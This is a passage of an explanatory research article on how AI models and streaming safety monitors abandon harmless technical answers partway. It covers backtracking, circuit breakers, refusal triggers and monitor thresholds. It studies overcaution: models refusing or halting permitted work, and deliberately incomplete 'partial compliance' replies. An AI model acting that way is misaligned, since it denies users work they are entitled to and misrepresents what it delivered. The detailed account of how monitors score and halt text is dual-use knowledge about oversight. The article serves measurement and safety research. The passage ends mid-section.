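# Measuring How Often AI Models Abandon Harmless Technical Answers Partway Through

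## What counts as abandoning a harmless answer partway?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Companies that offer these models try to keep them from helping anyone do serious harm, and some of their safeguards act after an answer has begun. Developers train some models to break off an answer that is turning harmful, and they also run separate monitors that check an answer as the model writes it and can halt it. Both safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work, such as an explanation of how doctors treat a poisoning. An *unwarranted stop* happens when a system starts answering a harmless request and then, for safety reasons, breaks off before finishing the task. It is one kind of *over-refusal*, which is any refusal of a harmless request, before or during the answer.

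Most published figures cover more than harmless answers abandoned partway. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure does not separate harmless requests from harmful ones, or stops midway from refusals before the model writes any text, so it does not show how often harmless answers break off.

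### How a model writes, and how it refuses

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Many applications show each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, which is called *streaming*. The user may therefore have read half an answer before any safeguard can check the whole answer.

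A model that has only learned language will answer almost anything. Developers then give it safety training, using example answers and scores to teach it to decline harmful requests. Declining a request is called a *refusal*. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the older form of this training, in which the model learns to either comply fully or refuse based on the request.

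As of 2024, safety training mostly shaped the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared two small chat models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their versions from before safety training. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The researchers also forced the versions without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so a model could look safe by learning little more than how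 to open a refusal.

The weakness of that shortcut was that a model that had begun a harmful answer tended to continue it. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. And when developers score a model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning for them to penalise. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that developers deliberately hold the trained model close to the original to keep it useful, and that changing the first tokens steers everything after them with little departure from the original.

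This is why developers wanted models that could stop late in an answer. Experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gave some reason to think this was possible. They suggest that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful text goes on, even when the model keeps writing. It is less clear whether the original problem persists in the largest current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 work for this claim.

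The *refusal layer* is the part of a system that made a refusal. It can be a check on the request before the model writes anything, the model itself, a *streaming monitor* (a separate classifier that scores the answer during writing) or, in some systems, a filter on the finished answer. Refusals from different layers look different to developers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, lists an error code for requests that fail a validation check, ordinary text for refusals that the model writes itself, and a special *stop reason* (the field in a provider's reply that records why generation ended) for answers that a streaming classifier halts.

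### One harmless request, several endings

Suppose a pharmacology student asks how nerve-agent antidotes work. A full answer would explain that nerve agents disable the enzyme that clears acetylcholine, a chemical messenger between nerves and muscles. Atropine blocks some of the receptors that the excess acetylcholine acts on, and drugs called oximes can reactivate the enzyme. Although this is textbook material, a model can still mishandle the request in at least six ways.

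| What happens | What the student gets | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any text | An apology, or an empty reply | Over-refusal, but not an unwarranted stop |
| The model declines in mid-answer | The part on atropine, then a sentence of refusal | Unwarranted stop |
| A monitor cuts the stream | Text that ends abruptly | Unwarranted stop |
| The model discards its draft and restarts | A refusal or a second answer | Unwarranted stop if the second attempt ends in refusal, otherwise a relative |
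| Another model takes over midway | Text from both models, or from the second alone | Unwarranted stop by the first model, though the student may still get an answer |
| The answer continues but omits the core | Fluent paragraphs without the mechanism | Relative |

The model's own change of course is the hardest of these to find in a log. It appears as ordinary text, so the stop reason can be the same as for a complete answer, and somebody has to read the reply to notice. The count also depends on how much must come before the refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a study of how refusals behave when developers make a model's word choice more random, annotators record how a reply opens and, separately, whether any content precedes the refusal. They class "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" as a reply that opens by complying, although it delivers nothing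 and leaves the person asking about as badly off as a refusal in the first word. A strict count of unwarranted stops would include only replies that give some of the requested content before the break.

That rule has an awkward consequence for monitors. In the documentation for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic illustrates the new stop reason with a reply that stops after "I would be happy to assist you. You can". The model had plainly started to answer, but the student would have learned nothing about antidotes. This reply is included if the count begins at the first token of a cooperative answer, but not if it begins at the first useful sentence. Either starting point is defensible if the person counting states which one they used.

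Some stops leave no text behind. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, when one of Google's filters blocks a response, it clears the text of the reply. A student whose application waits for the whole reply would see a blank, as if the system had refused at the start, even though the model had been writing for some time. The recorded reason for stopping distinguishes the two cases. If a filter instead withholds an answer after the model has finished it, the student loses just as much, but the model didn't stop partway, so this case is related to an unwarranted stop but isn't one.

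Some developers deliberately train models to discard a draft. In *backtracking*, the model emits a reset token, the system drops the earlier text and the model starts again. The student waits only a few extra seconds if the new attempt explains the antidotes properly, but goes without the answer if it ends in an apology.

*Fallback* means handing a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways this can happen mid-answer. With streaming, the second model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the system drops the first model's draft and the second model starts over, so the result looks like a refusal before any output. The usage record still lists the abandoned attempt and its tokens, so a developer who checks it can see that the first model had begun. How to classify a mid-answer handover depends on whether one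 is measuring the model or the whole service. Either way the handover happens, it is an unwarranted stop for the first model, but it is one for the service only if the second model also fails to finish. A handover before any text is a related case under both measures.

An answer that continues but leaves out its core may be the most troublesome related case, because the student may never notice. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this partial compliance, meaning a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no stated refusal. In its study, 480 people saw several kinds of refusal, and partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. User complaints are therefore a poor way to find it. The paper still classes partial compliance as a form of refusal, so a refusal rate based on its definition includes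 answers that never stopped.

Providers differ in how openly they withhold help. OpenAI now trains its models towards *safe completions*, which give as much help as its safety policies allow. When asked for the exact current, battery and wiring to set off a firework charge, GPT-5 declined at the outset to give the specifics and offered a checklist for equipment vendors instead, so the reader knows what is missing. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, and the user would not be notified. The company agreed to make the measure visible after an outcry.

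### Endings that only look alike

Many answers end early for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason is that the model reaches the developer's maximum number of tokens, perhaps in the middle of the sentence about oximes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate stop reasons for reaching this limit, for a refusal, and for filling the model's *context window*, the total amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI also uses different names for a length limit and a content filter. Network and server failures are errors rather than stop reasons, so a dropped connection may leave the student with half a sentence and no stop reason. An evaluator should discard that trial or run it again.

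Stop reasons are not always enough to classify a case. Google has a separate code for answers that its system halts because they may be reciting existing material, and a catch-all code for everything else. Anthropic's refusal label also covers more than safety. One of its categories is requests that could help build competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. If a machine-learning student's answer stops for that reason, a count of safety stops should exclude it because the stop comes from a commercial rule.

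A reader has to judge whether a model stopped because it lacked the ability to continue. A model that explains atropine and then writes that it has no access to this year's treatment guidelines has stopped because of a limit on its abilities. The annotators' rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* classifies "I don't have access to" as a refusal, which suits a study of how replies open but would inflate a count of safety stops. A clarifying question pauses the task. If the model asks whether the student means hospital treatment or the injectors that soldiers carry, the student can restart the task with a one-line reply.

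### Two tests of "unwarranted"

So far we have assumed that the student's request is harmless, but there are two reasonable ways to decide whether it is. A stop is unwarranted under the *policy test* if the provider's stated policy would have allowed the full answer, and under the *expert test* if qualified people in the field would have found the full answer acceptable.

The student passes both. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans designing or producing chemical weapons, and altering chemical agents to resist medical treatment. Explaining how the treatment works is neither of these, and any pharmacology lecturer would do it. The stop itself isn't evidence against the student either, since the policy states that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

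A toxicologist at a poison centre might instead ask for a detailed comparison of how well different oximes work against different nerve agents, to decide which drugs to stock. The request is *dual-use*, meaning the knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends, because a table of what each drug treats well also shows what it treats badly. Other clinical toxicologists would probably consider the question part of the job. But Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that educational biology questions should now mostly get through, while requests it considers dual-use, including toxicology requests, still went to a weaker model. If Fable 5 broke off the toxicologist's answer, the stop would be unwarranted under the expert test, but under the policy test, read against that announcement, it would count as the system working as designed.

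Even the policy test can give two results, depending on the document. The *Usage Policy* doesn't obviously forbid the toxicologist's comparison. The announcement about safeguards is stricter. It describes what Anthropic blocks, which is more than what it forbids and includes a safety margin of material that the company considers very likely benign. The documents also differ on computer security. The *Usage Policy* allows testing a system with its owner's authorisation, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation (confirming that a flaw is real) unless the user has applied for access. An evaluator who uses the policy test therefore has to name the document and its date.

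Outsiders can apply the policy test, at least where the policy is clear, and it measures whether a system does what its owner intended. Its serious drawback is that a provider can improve its score by declaring more subjects off limits. The expert test comes closer to measuring what users lose. But experts know their own intentions and their colleagues', and may give too little weight to the possibility that a stranger would send the same request to do harm. They will also disagree about borderline cases.

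The definition of "harmless" can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. In an invented example, 600 students and 400 professionals each ask a model one toxicology question, and a panel of toxicologists finds all 1,000 questions acceptable. The model stops partway through 6 of its answers to students and 100 of its answers to professionals. Under a policy that treats the professionals' questions as off limits, only the students' questions count as harmless, so the rate of unwarranted stops is 6 in 600, or 1%. If the panel's judgment is used instead, the rate is 106 in 1,000, or 10.6%.

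## How does training teach a model to break off, and why does it do so on harmless text?

Developers teach a model to break off by training it to change course partway through answers that have started to go wrong. Depending on the method, the model then refuses, starts again, deletes a passage or lapses into nonsense. None of the papers on these methods measures how often the trained model breaks off a long, harmless answer to an expert. The argument that training causes such stops therefore relies on how the methods work and on tests with shorter, easier material.

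Late refusals counter a model's tendency to finish a harmful answer it has begun, and they let it decide with more information. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that a model that must decide at its first word has only the request to go on, which may not reveal enough. In principle, late stopping could also help honest users, because a model that can stop later can start answering a request that merely sounds alarming. However, some of its mistaken refusals then come in the middle of the answer instead of at the start.

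### Backtracking, step by step

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to discard a draft and start again. The paper is two years old, but it describes each step and reports how often the models reset.

Each safety example consists of a request *x*, a safe answer *y⁺* and an unsafe answer *y⁻*. Ordinary supervised training discards the unsafe answer. The researchers instead cut openings of random length from it and ran them through Llama Guard 2, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, until it flagged one as unsafe. They wanted an opening long enough to contain a sign of harm but short enough that the model would waste few words before stopping. The model therefore learns where to stop from the classifier, including any of its mistakes.

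Call the flagged opening *u*, write R for the reset token, and let + join two texts. The first stage of training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −E[log p(R + y⁺ | x + u)] − E[log p(y⁺ | x)]

Here p(a | b) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to text *a* after text *b*, and E is an average over the examples. The loss shrinks as these probabilities grow. The first term teaches the model to reset and answer safely once it has written an unsafe opening, and the second teaches it to give the safe answer straight away. Neither term rewards the model for writing the unsafe opening *u*, because that would make such openings more common.

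The second stage uses *direct preference optimisation*, which takes pairs of texts and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Zhang and colleagues built one kind of pair in favour of resetting and one against it:

- u + R + y⁺ beats y⁻. After an unsafe opening, a reset is better than carrying on.
- y⁺ beats s + R + y⁻, where *s* is a random opening of the safe answer. Carrying on safely is better than resetting into an unsafe answer.

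The pair against resetting has a gap. Its losing text contains two faults, a needless reset and then an unsafe answer. Leaving out the request, which is the same throughout, the log-probability of that text is a sum:

log p(s) + log p(R | s) + log p(y⁻ | s + R)

The winning text also begins with *s*, so that term cancels. Training can then satisfy the pair by making a reset less likely after safe text, or by making unsafe text less likely after a reset. No pair compares a safe answer with a needless reset followed by another safe answer, so training never directly penalised that sequence. A safety classifier also labels refusals as safe, so training didn't directly penalise the model for beginning a good answer, resetting and apologising, which hurts honest users. Zhang and colleagues mention the missing kind of pair and say they left it out for simplicity.

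When the trained model runs, the software hides the discarded draft from the user, but the model can still read it while writing the replacement. The researchers expect reading the draft to make the replacement safer.

### How often the models reset, and how often they needed to

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 1,033 prompts from four collections of mostly harmful requests. After the first stage of training, the models hardly ever reset. After the second stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the prompts and Gemma on 60.6%. Llama's rate of unsafe answers was then 1.5%, compared with about 5% when it was trained on the same data without backtracking. Gemma's was 6.1%, compared with about 11%.

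Llama reset on one prompt in two, although the ordinary version would have given an unsafe answer to only about one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues take the high reset rates as a sign of false positives, meaning resets after a draft that was safe so far. In one of their examples, someone asks for a tutorial on spreading fake news. The model suggests that the user write it instead, resets, and then refuses more formally.

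The gap suggests that some resets were needless, but it doesn't measure how many. Backtracking training may change what a model writes before it resets, so the share of its drafts that were turning harmful may differ from the ordinary version's 5%. It also isn't always clear which resets were needless. When asked for a manifesto urging violent protest, the backtracking model wrote only "Sure," before it reset, while the ordinary version went on to write the manifesto. The discarded draft was harmless, but the reset was useful, and it worked more like a late judgment of the request than a reaction to the text. Counting needless resets would require reading the discarded drafts and judging where they were heading, and the paper reports no such count. Most of these requests also deserved a refusal, so even a needless reset usually replaced one refusal with another, which is wasteful but not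 an unwarranted stop.

In a further experiment, the researchers made resets less likely by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reset token's score, the number that the model turns into a probability. With no penalty, resets delayed the first usable token by about a second on average and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. A penalty of 5 lowers the odds of a reset at any given point by a factor of about 150. It removed most of the delay and left safety at a similar level, so many of the resets it prevented had probably not been preventing harm. A penalty of 20 made the model twice as unsafe as with no penalty.

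The models virtually never reset on ordinary tasks, which the paper tests with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that includes writing and mathematics, and a held-out sample of general conversations. On requests that mostly ask for harm, they reset about half the time. Neither result gives a rate for questions that fall between these, such as the pharmacology student's question about nerve-agent antidotes.

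### Circuit breakers

A model trained to backtrack has learned to react to harmful text, but it can still write it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that aims to make the model unable to continue such text. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. The method alters the representations that go with harmful answers.

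Training compares the model with a frozen copy of itself on two sets of text. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss ignores values below zero, so training pushes the representations to right angles and no further. On harmless text, the loss is the distance between the representations, which keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The weighting shifts gradually from the harmful set to the harmless set over 150 training steps. A trained model that starts a harmful answer should reach an internal state from which it can only refuse or write gibberish.

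Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from harmful training examples and kept only the answer, to get past the refusals that some models had already learned. This teaches the model to react to the text of an answer regardless of the request. A toxicologist's explanation of why she needs the material might therefore do less to keep the model from breaking off, although the paper doesn't test this.

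To test harmless requests, the researchers used 500 non-toxic English messages that users had sent to GPT-4, taken from the WildChat collection. Circuit breakers raised the number of refusals from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%) for Llama-3-8B, and from 10 (2.0%) to 17 (3.4%) for Mistral-7B, though the Mistral-7B increase could be chance. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same messages.

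These over-refusal rates do not separate refusals at the start from breakdowns midway. The researchers also counted differently for the two kinds of model. They searched the ordinary models' answers for stock refusal phrases. For models with circuit breakers, they also checked how improbable the text was, to catch gibberish that a phrase search would miss. The extra check was sensible, but it may account for part of the rise.

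The harmless training set also included XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Training on it probably helped, but it means XSTest can no longer fairly measure over-refusal in these models. The paper's remaining tests of ability cover instruction-following, knowledge and reasoning, where scores fell by less than 1%, but they don't include long answers on sensitive technical subjects.

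### Refusal at any depth

A more direct remedy for shallow safety training is to fine-tune the model on harmful answers that turn into refusals at a random point within roughly the first hundred tokens. Qi and colleagues, who showed that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens, also proposed this remedy. *Any-Depth Alignment* calls it deep alignment and points out that rewarding a model for breaking off abruptly conflicts with ordinary training, which rewards it for continuing smoothly.

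*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes an alternative that doesn't change the model's parameters. In chat software, a marker shows where the model's turn begins. Safety training puts refusals right after this marker, so the marker comes to carry a strong signal about harm. The method inserts the marker again partway through an answer. In one version, the system copies the answer so far at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. In the other version, a simple classifier called a *linear probe* reads the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stops the answer if it classifies that state as harmful.

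The paper ran both versions, and some rivals, on seven ordinary benchmarks and on XSTest. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Flagged or refused, seven ordinary benchmarks | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0 to 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Fine-tuning to refuse midway | 0 to 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is harmful | 0.1 to 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Inserted marker, short continuation | 0 to 0.6% | 6.2% |
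| Inserted marker, linear probe | 0 to 1.8% | 0.4% |

The first two rows show how often the model refused, while the other three show how often any of the periodic checks raised an alarm during an answer. The probe's 0.4% on XSTest is therefore the share of answers it would have interrupted. A system with the probe would refuse more of the prompts than that, because the underlying model still refuses about 14% of them by itself.

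The paper describes a substantial increase in over-refusal after fine-tuning, often to double-digit rates. But its results for Gemma show almost no change, with a slight fall on XSTest. The largest rise on an ordinary benchmark, from 1.5% to 2.0% on GPQA Diamond, is one question out of 198. The claim may rest on Llama-2-7B, the other model with a fine-tuned version, for which the paper does report more over-refusal. On this evidence, training a model to refuse midway only sometimes makes it refuse harmless requests.

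Of the results in these papers, an appendix comes closest to measuring unwarranted stops. It reports false-alarm rates for checks made at different points in the answer. Across nine models, the probe's rate stays near zero at every point, while the fine-tuned models become less stable further into the answer. That is encouraging for the probe, but the answers come from the same benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, short programs, factual questions and multiple choice. GPQA Diamond includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, but it only asks the model to choose one of four options. A model could pass all of these tests and still break off a three-page explanation of how a toxin works.

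### A penalty for backing up needlessly

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) calls it wasteful to discard pages of text because of one toxic phrase, and proposes going back only as far as the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the idea. Its models can write a token that names the kind of violation, followed by a command to go back a given number of tokens. The software removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there.

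The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers take a good answer, have a language model insert a harmful passage that fits the context, and teach the model being trained to delete the passage and resume the original answer. In the second, the model writes its own answers, and a *critic* (another language model) judges them. The reward depends on what the model did:

| What the model did | Reward |
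|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without going back | +1 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |
| Went back although there was no violation | −0.5 |
| Removed a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Removed a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

Unlike the preference pairs of Zhang and colleagues, this scheme directly penalises going back needlessly, but the penalty is mild. Suppose the critic will judge a passage to be a violation with probability *p*, the rest of the answer is clean, and any repair will succeed. The average reward is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, for leaving the passage alone and p − 0.5(1 − p), or 1.5p − 0.5, for going back. Going back has the higher average reward once *p* exceeds 3/7, about 43%, so the best strategy deletes some passages that are more likely harmless than not. If every repair turned out badly, the threshold would rise to about 65%.

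The critic also determines what counts as needless. If it wrongly flags a harmless sentence about a poison, the model gets the full reward for deleting it. Sel and colleagues tested the critic on 100 prompts with answers, and it was right about 98% of the time. But they describe the answers as containing violations of high, medium or low severity, and those three groups add up to 100, so the test set seems to have had no clean answers. If so, the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the critic flags harmless text. The critic's instructions suggest that it is sensitive, since one of the examples in them counts calling a registered nurse "she" as a violation.

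The paper reports neither a rate of needless retreats nor a test of over-refusal. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. But two of the four are purely mathematical, and the researchers had instructed the model inserting harmful passages to skip answers about mathematics and coding. Training was unlikely to make the model retreat in those subjects, so steady scores there are unsurprising. The inserted passages did cover topics such as health, illicit drugs, weapons and war. Doctors and military historians work with this material, and I would expect any mistakes to occur there.

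A needless retreat also looks different from a reset because the answer continues but lacks a sentence, perhaps the one with the dose. This is the answer without its core described earlier.

### Harmless cues that become reasons to refuse

A model trained on harmful examples may react to harmless text because those examples are full of harmless material. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is wrong, but training links the refusal to the whole request, including "create a video" and "Can you help me". The paper calls these harmless cues *refusal triggers*.

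To test the idea, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. They then measured how often models refused the rewritten requests before and after safety training. One of the training methods, like the fine-tuning described above, put a short cooperative opening before each refusal. When harmful examples carried a fifth of the weight in this training, Llama-2's refusals of the harmless rewrites rose from 22% to 67%. For looser rewrites, which dropped much of the original content, the rate after training was only 32%. As the explanation predicts, refusals were rarer when the wording was further from the training examples.

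The choice of harmless training examples also mattered. With a general collection of instructions, the same method raised Llama-2's refusal rate on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 0.2% to 51%. The rate was 1% when the examples were harmless requests built from the triggers. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and did not record where in the answer they came, so the figures do not separate immediate refusals from any that followed a cooperative opening.

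*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the same spread mathematically. When a training step teaches a model to give the refusal *y* to a request *x*, the probability of that refusal also changes for any other request *x′*:

ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similar the two requests are to the model, so the refusal spreads most to requests that closely resemble the harmful one. In the early and middle phases of training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10%. The wording of refusals may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each refusal in the training data into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reason that follows it. It finds that the stock statement itself contributes significantly to false refusals.

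All of these experiments concern cues in the request. The same effect may occur with cues in the answer, but none of these papers tests for it. The unsafe openings in the backtracking data also consist largely of ordinary words, and the model learns to reset after the whole opening. A harmful answer about nerve agents and a good answer about their antidotes would both explain how the agent disables an enzyme. A model that had learned to stop during the harmful answer could plausibly stop during the good one, after a student had already read a paragraph of it.

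### Decisions that form early in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer that the user sees. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the point at which such models settle on refusing. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final answers per chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed on whether to refuse much more than answers that shared only the prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

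The researchers then selected prompts for which some chains of reasoning led the model to comply and others led it to refuse. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from there. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, the first few sentences largely determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. For one prompt about identity theft, the model complied almost every time when its reasoning began by trying to figure out how someone might commit the crime, but refused all 15 times when it began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

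A chance phrase at the start of the reasoning could likewise tip the model towards refusing a harmless but alarming question. The study supports this only indirectly, since it used no expert tasks and examined the timing only on prompts chosen because their outcomes varied. A decision made in the reasoning comes before the visible answer, so it would normally produce a refusal before any output. It could cause a stop midway if the model reasons again between the parts of a longer task, but the study did not examine this.

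Repeating a request would help distinguish the explanations. If learned cues cause the model to break off, it should do so on most attempts at the same question, at about the same passage, and rewording the question should make this less frequent. If the cause is how the model's reasoning opens, the model should finish its answer to the identical question on some attempts and break off on others.

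## Why do separate safety monitors stop harmless answers midway?

A separate monitor can stop a harmless answer that the model would have finished, largely because the monitor has to assess unfinished text. It checks the text many times during one answer and can't undo a stop, so a single false alarm can end the answer. Some monitors may also have learned to react to alarming words regardless of context, but the evidence for that is mixed.

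### One answer under a monitor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Suppose the pharmacology student asks a model with this safeguard about nerve-agent antidotes. One classifier reads the request and can block it before the model writes anything. If the request passes, a second classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, without seeing the request. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. The estimate might rise while the model explains how nerve agents disable an enzyme, and fall once it reaches atropine. If the estimate ever exceeds a fixed threshold, the system cuts off the answer.

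The student keeps the text that has already appeared, unless the provider also clears it. The last visible word isn't always the one that triggered the classifier. In an early test of this system, for example, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered.

Whether the monitor stops an answer therefore depends on the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. They first graded the classifier on its estimate at each token, then gradually shifted to grading it on the highest estimate up to that token, because a stream that has stopped cannot restart. If the score for the student's answer crosses the threshold in the first paragraph, the model never writes the third, even if that paragraph would have made it clear that the answer is about treatment.

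Monitors differ in what they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers replaced a classifier that read only the request with one that reads the request and the growing answer together, scoring new tokens in batches. They made the change for security, to catch attackers who disguise harmful answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Seeing the request might also help such a classifier recognise a harmless answer.

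Other monitors read the internal state of the model that is writing. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, describes one that combines signals from several layers of the model and gives a separate probability for each category of risk. It raises a flag if any probability exceeds the threshold for its category. The software around the model can then report the flag, interrupt the answer or redirect it.

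### How often to check, and how many alarms to wait for

A monitor that scores every token can react fastest, but it often has to judge half a sentence. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) waits for a sentence break instead. It holds new text in a buffer, checks the whole answer so far at each break, and shows the user only the sentences that have passed. A false alarm still cuts off the rest of the answer, but the visible text ends with a complete sentence. Checks remain frequent, since the average chunk between breaks in the paper's tests was about ten tokens long.

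A third option is to score at regular checkpoints. PGuard scored the text once every ten tokens in most of its tests. Two of its three versions also update a running summary of the text at every token, so a score can reflect what came between checkpoints. The paper's rationale is that harm usually shows in phrases and passages, and seldom in one token.

The designer must also decide how many alarms should end an answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, let the operator choose a number *k* for their streaming content monitor, or SCM. If *c*ⱼ is the harm score of token *j* and θ is the threshold, the monitor halts the answer at the first token *i* for which

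(number of tokens *j* ≤ *i* with *c*ⱼ ≥ θ) ≥ *k*

Suppose the answer about antidotes is 400 tokens long and the monitor wrongly scores four of them as harmful: "nerve" at token 12, "agents" at token 13, "toxic" at token 90 and "lethal" at token 310. With *k* = 1, the monitor stops the answer at token 12, before the student has learned anything, whereas *k* = 5 lets it finish. But the count never resets, so if the student had asked for a longer answer and a fifth false alarm had come at token 520, the monitor would have stopped it there. A fixed *k* therefore protects long answers less well than short ones, which matters for experts because they often need long answers.

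Li and colleagues measured how *k* affects the monitor's precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that it flags). As *k* increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because about 56% of the answers in their data are harmless, these figures imply that the monitor flagged roughly 15% of harmless answers at *k* = 1 and 1.5% at the highest values. The share of harmful answers it missed grew from about 1% to 9%.

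Other rules forget old alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a widely tested monitor from Alibaba's Qwen team, needs two unsafe predictions in a row. In the example it would ignore "toxic" and "lethal", which stand alone, but it would have stopped the answer at "agents". Cunningham and colleagues train one of their classifiers on an average over the last *M* tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Here zₜ is the raw score at token *t*, before the classifier turns it into a probability, and the subscript *m* equals *M*. According to the paper, without the averaging, a single token with an extremely high score could cause the classifier to flag an entire harmless answer.

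### Judging an answer from its first half

Many safety classifiers learned their job from finished answers. It is tempting to run one on a growing answer by treating each unfinished version as if it were complete, and Li and colleagues tested what happens. They trained classifiers of three sizes on complete answers, then ran each on complete answers and on growing ones:

| Size of classifier (parameters) | Harmless answers flagged, reading the complete answer | Harmless answers flagged, reading it as it grows |
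|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% |

This is about the cleanest evidence that reading unfinished text causes false stops by itself. Both columns used the same training data and test answers, and differed only in how much text the monitor was given. Training a monitor to judge unfinished text helped a great deal. The 7-billion-parameter SCM, which was trained on labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers, flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers.

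Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in ready-made classifiers. Their test set, StreamSafe, includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Three classifiers designed for finished answers (Qwen3Guard-Gen, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3) flagged between 45% and 59% of the safe responses at some point as the text grew. Qwen3Guard-Stream, designed to check text as it is generated, flagged 12.59%. Reasoning may be especially hard to judge partway through, because a model can spend several sentences on what makes a request dangerous before it settles on a safe reply.

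### Do monitors fire at words or at harm?

Better training data doesn't remove the problem if the monitor learns the wrong lesson from it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that monitors trained on token labels learn to fire at isolated keywords. They offer an alternative that needs no such labels. It takes a classifier built for finished answers and splits its internal state into a large number of separate features, using a tool called a *sparse autoencoder*. From these it keeps the features, typically 32, that differ most between safe and unsafe examples. The risk score at token *t* is

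cₜ = Σⱼ sⱼ · vⱼ(t)

where vⱼ(t) is how strongly feature *j* is active at that token and sⱼ is how well the feature separates unsafe examples from safe ones. The answer stops when the score passes a threshold.

To compare timing, Fang and colleagues chose 300 safety-benchmark responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens that contained explicitly harmful content, and the first marked token counted as the onset of risk. The researchers ran three monitors on the responses and recorded the first token at which each would have stopped the response. They divided every position by the length of the response, so 0.2 means a fifth of the way through, and compared the distribution of stopping points with that of human-marked onsets.

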